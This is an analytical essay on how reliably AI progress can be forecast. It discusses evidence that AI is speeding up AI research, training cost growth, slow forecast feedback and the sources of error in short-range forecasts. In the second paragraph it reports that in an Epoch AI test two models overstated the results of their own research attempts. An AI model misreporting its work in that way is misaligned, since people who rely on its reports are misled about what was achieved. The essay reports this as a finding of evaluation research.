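The LessWrong user nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is needed to explain the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models from any company should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement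 learning a year later than OpenAI. This explains the timing well, but it doesn't account for whatever METR saw in the redacted evidence. That objection is unsatisfying, but it is the only one outsiders can make.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, gives a more direct reason for doubt. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

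The two findings are compatible because Epoch tested whether AI can come up with a major improvement alone, while METR estimated how fast people and AI progress together. METR also found that AI alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". Agents can speed up a laboratory a lot by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas.

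A long forecast depends on which of these jobs agents can take over. If people still have to do half of the work at their old speed, research can't become more than twice as fast, even if agents do the other half instantly. If agents also learn to supply the ideas, that limit disappears. The table shows progress in three simplified futures, measured in years of work at the old pace.

| Pace of progress from now on | After 1 year | After 3 years |
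|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old pace | 1 | 3 |
| Stays twice as fast | 2 | 6 |
| Twice as fast in the first year, then doubles every year | 2 | 14 |

After one year, the second and third futures look the same. After three years, the third is more than twice as far ahead.

Small differences in the evidence therefore lead to very different dates. In February, Thomas Kwa's simple eight-parameter model put the automation of 99% of AI research at around 2032, according to METR's list of informal research *Notes*. Nine months later, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

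Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much a forecast can depend on a single estimate. It takes the claim of a fourfold gain to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings. It describes this as very unlikely, but says that believing it would lead to a much earlier forecast for advanced AI.

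Better data could settle part of the argument. Many improvements in training methods help more as models get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. This means that past progress came partly from having more chips, and that automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would progress more slowly than the record suggests. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure progress, and asks them to publish the figures that would show its size.

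There is moderately good evidence that AI speeds up AI research at one company, but only weak evidence about whether the effect will grow. I would be wary of any predicted date after about 2028 that comes without stated assumptions about this.

### Money, chips, power and law

A trend in capability lasts only if people keep paying for it, which can't be assumed for long. As an illustration, if the computation used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year and the price per unit of computation falls by a third, the cost rises 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 billion today, the largest run would cost $2.7 billion next year, $19 billion in three years and $18 trillion in ten, which is more than half of what the US economy produces in a year. The trend could easily continue for one more year, but not for ten unless training becomes much cheaper or progress comes from something other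 than larger training runs.

Investors can lose patience sooner than that, and a power station or chip factory can open years late. Governments and companies may also slow development on purpose. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan is interested in shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss. One concern, as Lorica describes it, is that laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A limit could therefore change where progress happens without stopping it, which makes its effect on time horizons hard to predict even if forecasters know it is coming.

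There is strong evidence that such changes will eventually matter, but much less about when, or even in which direction. A government that sees AI as a race might spend enough to keep the trend going longer than private investors would.

### Outcomes that come too late

Forecasters get fewer chances to learn from their mistakes when they forecast further ahead. Someone who makes 20 one-year forecasts every year will have 200 results after ten years, and can correct a habit of guessing too low after the first 20. With ten-year forecasts, they would have only the first 20 results by then, and would have made all their forecasts up to that point without feedback. The methods and models will probably also have changed so much that forecasters can learn little from those results.

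Forecasters can find mistakes sooner in short-range forecasts about AI. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and he could compare that with METR's estimate before the year was over. A similar mistake in a forecast for 2036 could go unnoticed for a decade.

Tetlock identified superforecasters in tournaments whose questions usually closed within about a year, so even their skill has mostly been shown at short range. They may well be better than other people at longer-range forecasts too, but the tournaments didn't test that. It is hard to say how much accuracy forecasters lose through slow feedback, because a proper experiment would take decades.

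### Why look far ahead at all?

Some errors matter less over a long period. If a record-setting model comes out three months late, the delay is a quarter of a one-year forecast but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Many companies also release models over several years, so one unusual model has little effect on the average pace. This is a good reason to prefer a forecast of "about tenfold a year over the next three years" to a guess about one model in a particular month, provided that the pace doesn't change.

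Some limits on growth are clearer over longer periods. We don't need a theory of AI to know that spending can't rise 2.7-fold every year for ten years. A long forecast can rule out some futures with more confidence than a short forecast can distinguish a three-month doubling time from a four-month one, but many futures remain possible.

A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If being unprepared would do ten times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above about 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after including the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. *AI 2027* gave its version of AGI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A government could think both forecasts unreliable and still fund the preparation, because either would justify it. But it couldn't use them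 to decide whether to stop training accountants, since that depends on which one is right.

### What can already go wrong within a year?

Several of these causes also affect short-range forecasts. The next table compares pairs of forecasts that differ in only one respect. Each figure is the higher forecast divided by the lower one, and the doubling time is 3.6 months except where stated.

| Difference between the two forecasts | After 12 months | After 36 months |
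|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.1 or every 4.9 months | 10 | 890 |
| Same pace throughout, or half the pace from the midpoint on | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Starting horizon of 86 or 43 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Record-setting model on time or three months late | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Over one year, a wrong growth rate is already the largest source of error, but a poor starting value or a late release causes about as much error as a change in the trend halfway through. Over three years, errors from the starting value and the release date are small compared with those from the growth rate or a change in the trend.

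Outsiders also have trouble seeing a change in the trend that has already happened. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could read the recent data as a single jump at Mythos followed by the usual pace. The internal models rule out that reading. A one-year forecast based on public data may therefore start from a growth rate that Anthropic's staff know is out of date.

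Measurement can fail even within a year, as METR found when its January suite was nearly saturated by February. Deliberate slowdowns are possible, but the ones so far have been short. OpenAI's pause in July lasted two weeks, about 4% of the period a one-year forecast covers. Companies will train most of the next six months' models on chips they already have, so a new law or a fall in investment has less time to take effect.

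It is harder to say how much AI's contribution to AI research affects the reliability of a one-year forecast. A doubling of the pace of progress would matter within a year, but a year is probably too short to show whether the pace will keep rising. Slow outcomes and vague targets cause the least trouble at this range. A forecast for December 2027 that names a test, a standard and a source can be checked in about a year, unless agents become too capable for the test to measure before then.
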